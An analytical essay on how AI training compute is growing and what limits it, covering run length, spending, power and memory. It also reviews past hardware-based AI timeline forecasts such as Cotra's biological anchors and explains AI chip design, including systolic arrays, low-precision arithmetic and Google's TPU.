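All of these figures are for peak speed, and memory has improved much more slowly. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only about 8% a year, doubling every nine years. When chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, the gain from newer chips is therefore far smaller than the peak-speed figures imply. Better chips also don't guarantee lower rental prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly GPU rental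 prices had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight.

### How long can training runs get?

Training time will probably be the first source of growth to run out. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues pointed out in *The Longest Training Run* that a developer who starts later can use better hardware and better algorithms, so a run beyond a certain length will produce a worse model than a shorter run that starts later and finishes on the same day.

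A simple version of the calculation shows where this point lies. If a run lasts *L* years and must finish on a fixed date, its effective compute is proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

where *g* is the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. The first factor rewards a longer run, and the second penalises it for starting with older technology. The product is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI uses growth of 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times for hardware price-performance, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Its 90% interval runs from 6 to 14 months.

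Training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, Epoch AI noted that recent large runs often took up to 90 days, which would leave room for them to become about three times longer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* adds that runs rarely exceed six months.

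The limit on run length is soft, because developers can add new chips partway through a run with some engineering effort, which reduces the disadvantage of starting early. The limit also depends on how fast chips improve. If they stopped improving, the same formula would give a best length of about 11 months, so developers could make up for a little of the lost hardware progress by training for longer.

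Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of the current fivefold, unless developers spent more to add chips faster than they do now.

### How long can spending keep growing?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of this money goes on data-centre leases, power contracts and upkeep rather than computing power.

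Leading AI developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole, which they can do only by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

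After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The largest buyers' capital spending is catching up with the cash their operations generate. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Companies can also raise money in other ways, as Alphabet did recently when it sold $85 billion of shares.

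Lenders have also financed much younger companies. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, including $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors in the remaining $4.5 billion have no such protection and receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion.

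Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the deals support that for the next year or two. They are weaker evidence that finance would remain available in a downturn, because suppliers are guaranteeing loans that pay for their own products. If demand for AI fell, those suppliers would lose sales and also have to pay out on the guarantees.

Analysts expect spending to level off, but their recent forecasts have been much too low. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth until 2030. But the consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026). The forecast plateau is therefore poor evidence about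 when growth will slow, although spending clearly can't keep growing at the rates of the past two years for long once it reaches $1 trillion.

### Power, memory and construction

Spending takes time to turn into computing power. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Few sites have the large power connection, permits and equipment that a developer needs. Anthropic's plan relies on five projects with several developers, partly so that construction can go ahead in many places at once.

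According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing uses tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, comparable to New York State. When power is scarce, a chip's value depends on how much it can calculate per watt. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips per watt of rated power rose by 55% a year, faster than their speed per dollar. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, while their computing power roughly quadrupled each year. On a logarithmic scale, better efficiency provided about a fifth of the growth in computing power.

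Memory is also in short supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory stacked beside the processor) limited AI chip production in 2025, while processor manufacturing did not. Three companies supply most of the world's memory chips. The investment bank Jefferies links their new power over prices to this consolidation and to the effective end of Moore's law in memory, as reported in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). If memory gets more expensive, AI chips may too, which would offset some of the gain from better processors.

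These constraints have not yet stopped the largest sites from growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless a larger site opens first, the doubling time would lengthen to at least eleven months.

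### What happens when budgets level off

Growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in computation per dollar. If spending grows by a factor *b* each year and computation per dollar by a factor *h*, better chips account for a share ln *h* / (ln *b* + ln *h*) of the growth. The table shows how this share changes if chips improve by 40% a year, and how long a tenfold increase in compute takes with and without that improvement.

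| Annual growth in spending | Share due to chips | Tenfold increase, chips improving | Tenfold increase, chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 21% | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.7× | 39% | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.2× | 65% | 4.4 years | 12.6 years |
| None | 100% | 6.8 years | Never |

The spending growth in the first row is close to the recent growth in the cost of frontier training runs. At that rate, losing all chip progress would add less than five months. The second row matches the growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies, and there the delay would be more than a year and a half. If spending grew by 20% a year, similar to the recent growth in those companies' cash flow, losing all chip progress would nearly triple the time.

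Better chips have recently accounted for a larger share of the growth in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips grew by a factor of 2.5 in the year to the last quarter of 2024, while price-performance improved by a factor of 1.4, so better chips accounted for 29% of the growth. Over the following year, spending grew by a factor of only 1.6 and price-performance by 1.8, which raised the share to 57%. The arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made 2025 an unusually good year. But even if price-performance improved at its average rate of 49% a year, better chips would account for about 44% of the current growth in new computing capacity, which is increasing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

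Flat budgets would slow the growth of computing power gradually, because companies keep the chips they already own. If annual purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then levelled off, the total stock would still grow by 60% in the first year and 38% in the second, ignoring retirements, even with no further improvement in chips. Without better chips, growth would continue to slow each year and stop once new purchases only replaced old hardware.

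## What did earlier forecasts expect from hardware, and what happened?

Forecasters have used hardware trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive since at least the 1980s, so we can test the argument for delay against past forecasts. Recent forecasts of how fast chips would improve were often close. Forecasters went wrong mainly by underestimating how much companies would spend and how quickly algorithms would improve.

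### Moravec, Kurzweil and the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations the human brain performs per second, then extrapolated hardware trends to predict when computers would match it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s.

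The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good compared with what most people would probably have said at the time. That seems generous to Moravec, whose first date was wrong and whose second was thirty years later. Kurzweil and Legg could still be right, despite a marked slowdown in the price trend that was already visible by 2017.

### Two posts from 2017

Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, checked whether computing was still getting cheaper at its usual pace. Its price had fallen tenfold about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but in her data a tenfold fall now took about twelve years. She used the theoretical speeds of GPUs listed on Wikipedia and Passmark benchmark results, and warned that she had found conflicting numbers everywhere. Over only a few years, errors in the data could hide half an order of magnitude of progress.

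A tenfold gain in twelve years is 21% a year. Later estimates for AI hardware are 30% to 50% a year, or a tenfold gain in about six to nine years. So progress did slow, but less for AI hardware than Grace's figures suggested. Nvidia didn't introduce tensor cores until 2017, so her data could hardly have included them.

A month later, *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, used her result to estimate when the hardware would become affordable. It started from estimates that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP/s, which cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour at 2015 prices. Organisations would probably wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. At the top of the range, the price would have to fall by a factor of up to 10,000, which would take until 2063 at twelve years per tenfold fall. In the middle of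 the range, the hardware was already about affordable.

But developers would also have to train the system. The post compared this to raising a child. Its guess was that training would take tens to thousands of attempts, each using one to three years of brain-equivalent computation. This added 10 to 30 years to the forecast, and the resulting probability of human-level AI arriving peaked in the mid to late 2030s.

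That date could still prove right, but several of the assumptions behind it have already proved wrong. The post predicted that transistor density would stop rising around 2021 or 2022, when chips would reach the Landauer limit. Density is still rising slowly, and chips are nowhere near that limit. Prices have fallen somewhat faster than the predicted tenfold per decade. The biggest error was about demand. The post gave a range of 15% to 100% a year for growth in AI chip sales, used about 15%, and attributed much of Nvidia's recent growth to fads. In 2024, spending on AI chips grew by about 150%.

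### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most influential forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated when a developer could first afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

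Epoch AI explains the calculation in two parts. The first is the compute that training would take with 2020 algorithms. Cotra estimated this using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". The lowest, about 10²⁸ FLOP, was based on the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was based on the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history. She gave most weight to anchors in between, for which she assumed a neural network with the brain's processing power and estimated how much data it would need.

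The second part is how much computation developers could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. These assumptions gave a median date for transformative AI of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and an 8% chance that it would arrive before 2030.

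Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and thought that a conversation with an expert could easily change them. Hardware prices had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, but she was reluctant to project that slower trend over a much longer period. She also expected specialising chips for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years, as Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She reasoned that data movement made up 70–80% of a GPU's cost, so keeping memory closer to the arithmetic could cut total costs by a factor of three. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could save another factor of two.

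Her rate has held up well. Epoch AI's long-run trend for AI chips is also a doubling of price-performance about every two and a half years. Her starting level was much too low, though, and she corrected it in 2022. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed, not a third. Together these corrections raise her starting level by a factor of between 6 and 13. By 2023, price-performance had already passed her revised forecast for 2025.

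### The superforecasters' lower estimates

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model for Hadshar to use the answers in it. The table compares these answers with what has happened so far.

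| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7–2.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | Above $35 million by 2023 |
| Spending on it then doubles every | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months (since 2020) |
| Compute needed for a given result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 6–8 months |

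The model gives a date of around 2090 with the superforecasters' median answers, and about 2065 even with their most aggressive ones. Different assumptions about growth in spending were the largest single cause of the gap with Cotra's forecast. She worked backwards from what companies might pay for a transformative system, while many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs.

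The gap in hardware prices comes partly from what the questions asked. The tournament asked about the retail price of ordinary computation, so the forecasters had no reason to include lower-precision arithmetic or other gains specific to AI. They also put less weight on new technologies such as optical computing. Some also made the mistake of relying on old data, so they predicted future prices that were higher than prices already were when they made their forecasts.

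The superforecasters themselves thought transformative AI much less likely than these dates imply. Asked directly, they gave only a 3.75% chance that it would arrive by 2070, where "transformative" means that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. Hadshar got about 35% by putting their inputs into Cotra's model. Yet *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI", under a different definition, by 2060. Their scepticism was therefore mostly about AI's effect on the economy and had little to do with hardware.

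### How much did each error matter?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. It relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of actual trends with the assumptions of Tom Davidson's model, which built on Cotra's. By these figures, training compute has grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year.

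According to the review, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, but that figure is the actual growth in training compute alone. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4 (1.32 for prices, 1.41 for spending and 1.3 for algorithms), whereas effective compute grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 56% of the difference and training compute for 44%.

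A rough calculation converts these errors into years. The review puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and Cotra's requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. At 2.4-fold growth a year, closing that gap would take 31 years, which happens to match her median almost exactly. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4× | 2051 |
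| Cotra's, with actual chip progress (1.4×) | 2.6× | 2049 |
| Cotra's, with actual growth in training compute | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with actual algorithmic progress | 5.6× | 2036 |
| Actual growth throughout | 10.7× | 2032 |
| Cotra's, with no chip progress | 1.8× | 2065 |
| Actual growth, with no chip progress | 7.6× | 2034 |

The calculation leaves out the rapid rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she set on later growth, so the differences between rows are more meaningful than the dates. Correcting her chip forecast moves the date by only two years, compared with fifteen for algorithms and thirteen for training compute. Most of the shift from training compute is due to spending.

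The last two rows bear on the argument for delay. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The objection has some merit with her inputs, because an end to chip progress would have caused a delay of 14 years, but at the actual rates of growth the delay would have been about two years.

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, from 2012. The compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow, well-defined benchmark. This adjustment accounts for about a third of her error. The rest arose because the study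 measured progress on matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task, and efficiency has improved much faster on hard tasks.

How much faster is still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of halving times for language models, ranging from 6 to 8 months. The studies behind *GATE* found 9 to 16 months, and if the true figure is near 16, Cotra's error would be much smaller.

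Crox's recalculation also suggests that growth rates were only part of the problem. Updating them moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also had to lower the compute requirement, arguing that the models of 2024 could already do a few percent of AI research tasks. That judgment about the models' abilities is harder to check than a growth rate.

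### Constantin's memory limit

In 2023 Constantin made a more specific case for delay, based on memory. The largest models took about six months to train, and even when chips were used efficiently, about 40% of that time, or two and a half months, was spent moving data to and from memory. She assumed that memory bandwidth would keep growing at about 19% a year, the rate that had produced 30-fold growth over the previous twenty years, and that developers would let the time spent moving data double at most. She calculated that training compute could then grow at most threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, while the trend at the time implied 631-fold growth by 2030.

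GPT-4 had probably taken 60 to 150 times as much compute as GPT-3, so another jump of that size was far off in her scenario, which she summed up as "getting GPT-5 in 2040". Her limits are close to what growth in bandwidth alone would allow. If the time spent on memory could also double, her limits would be about 6-fold and 36-fold, still far below the trend.

OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, but companies choose their models' names, so growth in compute is a better test. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, compute would grow as much in eight months as Constantin allowed for by 2030, and as much in less than two years as she allowed for by 2040.

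Constantin assumed in a footnote that batch size would stay constant, and that premise failed. A batch is the set of examples that a model processes before it updates its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for many examples, so larger batches allow more arithmetic per fetch, and compute can grow faster than bandwidth. Larger batches also let developers divide the examples among more chips, each with its own memory, so total bandwidth grows with the number of chips. Constantin had considered buying more chips but rejected that solution because she expected memory access to take up too much of the training time.

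She was right that memory improves slowly, but she listed reasons why her limit might not hold. One was FlashAttention, which computes part of a language model with fewer reads and writes to memory and had tripled the training speed of GPT-2. Another was to stop storing redundant copies of data across chips, which had made training a model with a billion parameters eight times as fast. If such methods loosened the memory limit by a factor of ten or more, she thought compute could grow 100-fold to 1,000-fold by 2030. Fivefold annual growth would pass 1,000-fold in late 2027.

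### Veedrac's case for more room

A blogger who writes as Veedrac took the opposite view in 2021, arguing that hardware still had a great deal of room to improve. In Veedrac's account, transistor density had followed a steady exponential trend for fifty years, and the physical limits were further away than people claimed. Stacking could add orders of magnitude more. If shrinking stopped anyway, AI developers could buy more silicon. Veedrac imagined a project spending $10 billion on a single model, enough to buy processors made from about 100,000 wafers.

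Veedrac graded these claims in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. The density forecast did worst. The densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020, largely because SRAM had stopped shrinking, and Veedrac admitted not foreseeing how serious that would be. Ordinary memory chips did slightly better than expected, with density still doubling about once a decade. But little more was heard of most of the new kinds of memory that had looked promising in 2021, and one of the best known, 3D XPoint, was discontinued. Veedrac had overestimated the benefit of having ten possible solutions to one problem when nearly all new technologies of this kind fail.

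Another claim was that AI performance would rise along with transistor density. Veedrac found this impossible to grade, because performance had risen far faster than density, partly because chips had become more specialised. Designers had devoted more of each chip to systolic arrays, which are grids of simple units that multiply matrices. Energy efficiency had improved less. Veedrac quotes, with some irony, an AI model's estimate that chips did about 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as in 2021.

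Veedrac answered only "Yeah" to the question of whether funding could grow enough to buy far more compute. Four cloud companies alone expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, over seventy times the imagined budget, though that money pays for much more than one model.

So forecasting transistors or memory well was little help in forecasting compute. Constantin was right about slow memory but greatly underestimated compute. Veedrac was too optimistic about density but right that compute would keep growing. The largest measurable errors were about algorithms and spending, and errors about chip prices were small by comparison. But all these forecasts have so far been tested only in years when AI budgets were growing very quickly. By the same rough calculation, if spending had grown only at the pace Cotra assumed while algorithms still improved threefold a year, a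 halt in chip progress would have caused a delay of between three and four years instead of two.

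## How does a chip built for neural networks gain its advantage?

An AI chip devotes a larger share of its energy and silicon to arithmetic than a general-purpose processor does. This is possible because neural networks repeat one simple operation billions of times, in an order that hardly ever depends on the results. They also tolerate much less precise numbers than most scientific software does. In the decade to 2022, design changes that exploited these properties raised the headline speed of Nvidia's GPUs far more than smaller transistors did, although much of the difference comes from counting the switch to less precise numbers as a speed gain.

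### The same step, over and over

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. The neurons in a layer share the same inputs, so their weights form a grid, or matrix, and computing the layer means multiplying the inputs by that matrix. Nearly all the work consists of repeating one step, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total.

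Matrix multiplication also uses the same numbers many times. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiply-accumulates but has only two million inputs, so each input is used a thousand times. A chip that fetches each number once and keeps it near the arithmetic units can avoid most of the traffic to and from memory.

### Where a general-purpose processor uses its energy

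Once supply voltages stopped falling, power became the main limit on computing performance, as Horowitz argued in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). He concluded that further progress would require specialised processors. His estimates of the energy used by basic operations on a 45 nm process show why. Most of the figures below are those estimates as reproduced in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023). The range for managing an instruction comes from a later version of the estimates, in 2026 Stanford lecture slides.

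| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Managing one CPU instruction | 20–40 |
| Reading 32 bits from external memory | 640 |

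A 16-bit multiply-accumulate takes 1.5 picojoules, while managing the instruction that triggers it takes 13 to 27 times as much. One read from external memory takes as much energy as about 430 multiply-accumulates. The instruction overhead is proportionally larger for very simple operations. Dally cites Evangelos Vasilakis's 2015 measurements of an Arm CPU, in which an instruction took about 250 picojoules. A 16-bit addition on a similar manufacturing process takes 0.032 picojoules, so about one part in 8,000 of the energy goes into the addition.

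CPUs guess which way a program will branch, reorder instructions to avoid waiting, and keep copies of data that they may need again. They need the circuitry for this because the next step in ordinary software often depends on the outcome of the last one. The steps of a matrix multiplication are known in advance, so a chip doesn't need to guess them.

Horowitz's figures are old, but arithmetic still takes little energy compared with memory access. By Ho and colleagues' 2023 estimates, a 16-bit operation now takes about a fifth of the energy Horowitz listed for it, and fetching a bit from external memory takes about a quarter of his figure.

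### Systolic arrays

A systolic array is a grid of simple cells. On each clock cycle, every cell does one multiply-accumulate and passes its numbers to its neighbours without going through memory.

Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has weights 1 and 3, and the second has weights 2 and 4. For inputs of 5 and 6, the outputs should be 5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 5×2 + 6×4 = 34. For a second example with inputs of 7 and 8, they should be 31 and 46.

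The chip first loads the weights into a two-by-two grid, where they stay, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while running totals move down. The first input of each example enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one tick later, when the total from the top row arrives.

| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
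|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | – |
| 3 | – | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The answers, in bold, come out of the bottom row. The array has read eight numbers from memory, four weights and four inputs, and done eight multiply-accumulates with them. A processor that fetched both factors for every multiplication would have read sixteen numbers, and might also have stored and reloaded the running totals. With a longer stream of examples, all four cells would be busy at almost every tick.

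The saving grows with the size of the grid. In a grid 256 cells wide, each input is used in 256 multiply-accumulates. Dally puts a read from a large on-chip memory at about 50 picojoules. Spread over 256 operations, that is about 0.2 picojoules each, the same as the energy for one 8-bit multiplication.

A bigger grid can slow the chip down, though, because matrices don't always fill it. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, modelled doubling the width and height of the 256-by-256 grid in Google's first AI chip, and found that average performance fell slightly. One of their networks used a 600-by-600 matrix, which the chip has to split into nine 256-by-256 tiles, taking 18 microseconds in total. With 512-by-512 tiles it needs only four, but each takes four times as long, so the total rises to 32 microseconds. About two-thirds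 of the area of those larger tiles is empty.

### Shorter numbers

Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply. In long multiplication on paper, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers quarters the work. Horowitz's energy figures roughly follow the same rule. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.4 times as much energy as a 16-bit one, and a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules, about 16 times as much as an 8-bit one.

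The energy needed to move a number rises only in proportion to its length in bits. Since chips have to move numbers as well as multiply them, halving the bits usually only doubles throughput. Both Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues give this rule of thumb, and Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, follows it closely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, the B200 performs 1.12 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in Nvidia's 32-bit format for neural networks, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ with 16 bits, 4.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8 and 10 × 10¹⁵ with 4. Halving the bits also eases the memory wall, because the same memory can hold twice as many weights and the same wires can carry twice as many.

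Using fewer bits per number makes the arithmetic less accurate. A 4-bit format can represent only sixteen values. If they are evenly spaced whole numbers, rounding can change a small number by as much as a third, according to Dally, while a 4-bit floating-point format keeps the worst error to 13%. Neural networks can tolerate these errors partly because errors in a sum of thousands of products tend to cancel out. Developers can also retrain a network with the rounding included, so that its weights adjust.

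Hardware can recover some of the lost accuracy. Nvidia explains that in its 4-bit format, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes an average of 4.5 bits. If a block contains only small numbers, the chip can spread the available values over that narrow range. Dally described another method in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Most weights are close to zero, so the method cuts off the few extreme ones and uses all sixteen values where the weights are dense. Choosing the cut-off well makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

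### Larger instructions and skipped zeros

A GPU uses far less energy than a CPU to manage its instructions, because it does not predict which instructions will come next. Even so, Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules on a 45 nm process, whatever the instruction does. Designers can therefore save energy by making each instruction do more arithmetic.

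| 16-bit instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-accumulate | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
| Four multiply-accumulates | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% |
| Multiplication of two 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% |

Including the overhead, each operation takes about 16 picojoules in the first row and 1.1 in the last, so large instructions alone reduce the energy about 14-fold. The percentages here differ from those on Dally's slide, which gives overhead relative to the arithmetic for the small instructions (2,000% and 500%) and apparently as a share of the total for the large ones. In his 2026 lecture, Dally put the overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%.

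Chips can also skip multiplications by zero. Dally and his colleagues found in 2015 that they could remove most of a neural network's weights, setting them to zero, without losing accuracy. Chips took several more years to exploit this, because the remaining weights are scattered irregularly and fast chips need data to arrive in a regular order. Nvidia's solution, introduced in 2020, requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. The chip skips the zeros, which doubles its peak speed. Since this helps only if developers have pruned a network to fit the pattern, Del Sozzo and colleagues report speeds with and without this feature.

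### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running the speech-recognition networks on CPUs would require twice as many data centres. Its engineers designed, built and installed their own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. The TPU entered service in 2015. It could only run networks that were already trained, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

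The TPU is built around a systolic array of 256 × 256 cells, or 65,536 in total, each with an 8-bit multiplier. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, at 700 million ticks per second, so the peak rate is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations per second. Memory buffers cover 37% of the chip, arithmetic units 30%, and control circuits 2%. The TPU has about a dozen instructions, and a single one can occupy part of the chip for thousands of ticks.

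Jouppi and colleagues compared Google's TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU used in the same data centres. They tested the chips on six neural networks that represented 95% of the TPU's workload.

| TPU compared with | Speed | Performance per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Haswell CPU | 14.5–29× | 41–83× |
| K80 GPU | 13–15× | 25–29× |

The lower figure in each range gives the six networks equal weight, and the higher one weights them by how much Google used them. The figures for performance per watt leave out the server that hosts the chips. With the server included, the TPU's performance per watt was 17 to 34 times the CPU's and 14 to 16 times the GPU's. The TPU's speed relative to the GPU also varied widely between networks, from no faster on one to 60 times as fast on another.

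The TPU achieved this while running at only 23% of its peak speed on average. Its external memory supplied 34 gigabytes per second, so the chip could reach its peak only if it performed about 1,350 multiply-accumulates with each byte of weights it loaded. The most heavily used kind of network, which accounted for 61% of the workload, required at most 200 per byte. Google's engineers calculated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed, whereas a faster clock would have made little difference on average.

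Chips that run language models have the same problem today. Dally explains in his lecture that a chip generating text for a single user has to read all the model's weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and uses each weight in only one multiplication. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each weight several times per read, but each user then waits longer.

### Why the TPU's rivals were easy to beat

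The CPU was running the networks in floating-point arithmetic, while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Google's engineers had written efficient 8-bit CPU code for only one network, which ran about 3.5 times faster as a result. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that if the other networks had sped up as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

The K80 was based on a GPU design from 2012, intended for graphics and scientific computing, and had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. Google also ran it without its Boost mode, which raises the clock speed. On the one network it tested with Boost, the GPU was 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times the power, so performance per watt barely improved.

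Limits on response time reduced throughput more on the CPU and GPU than on the TPU. Developers required one of the main networks to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. CPUs and GPUs work most efficiently on large batches of requests, but waiting for a large batch to build up would have broken that limit. With small batches, the CPU reached 42% of its maximum throughput and the GPU 37%, compared with 80% for the TPU.

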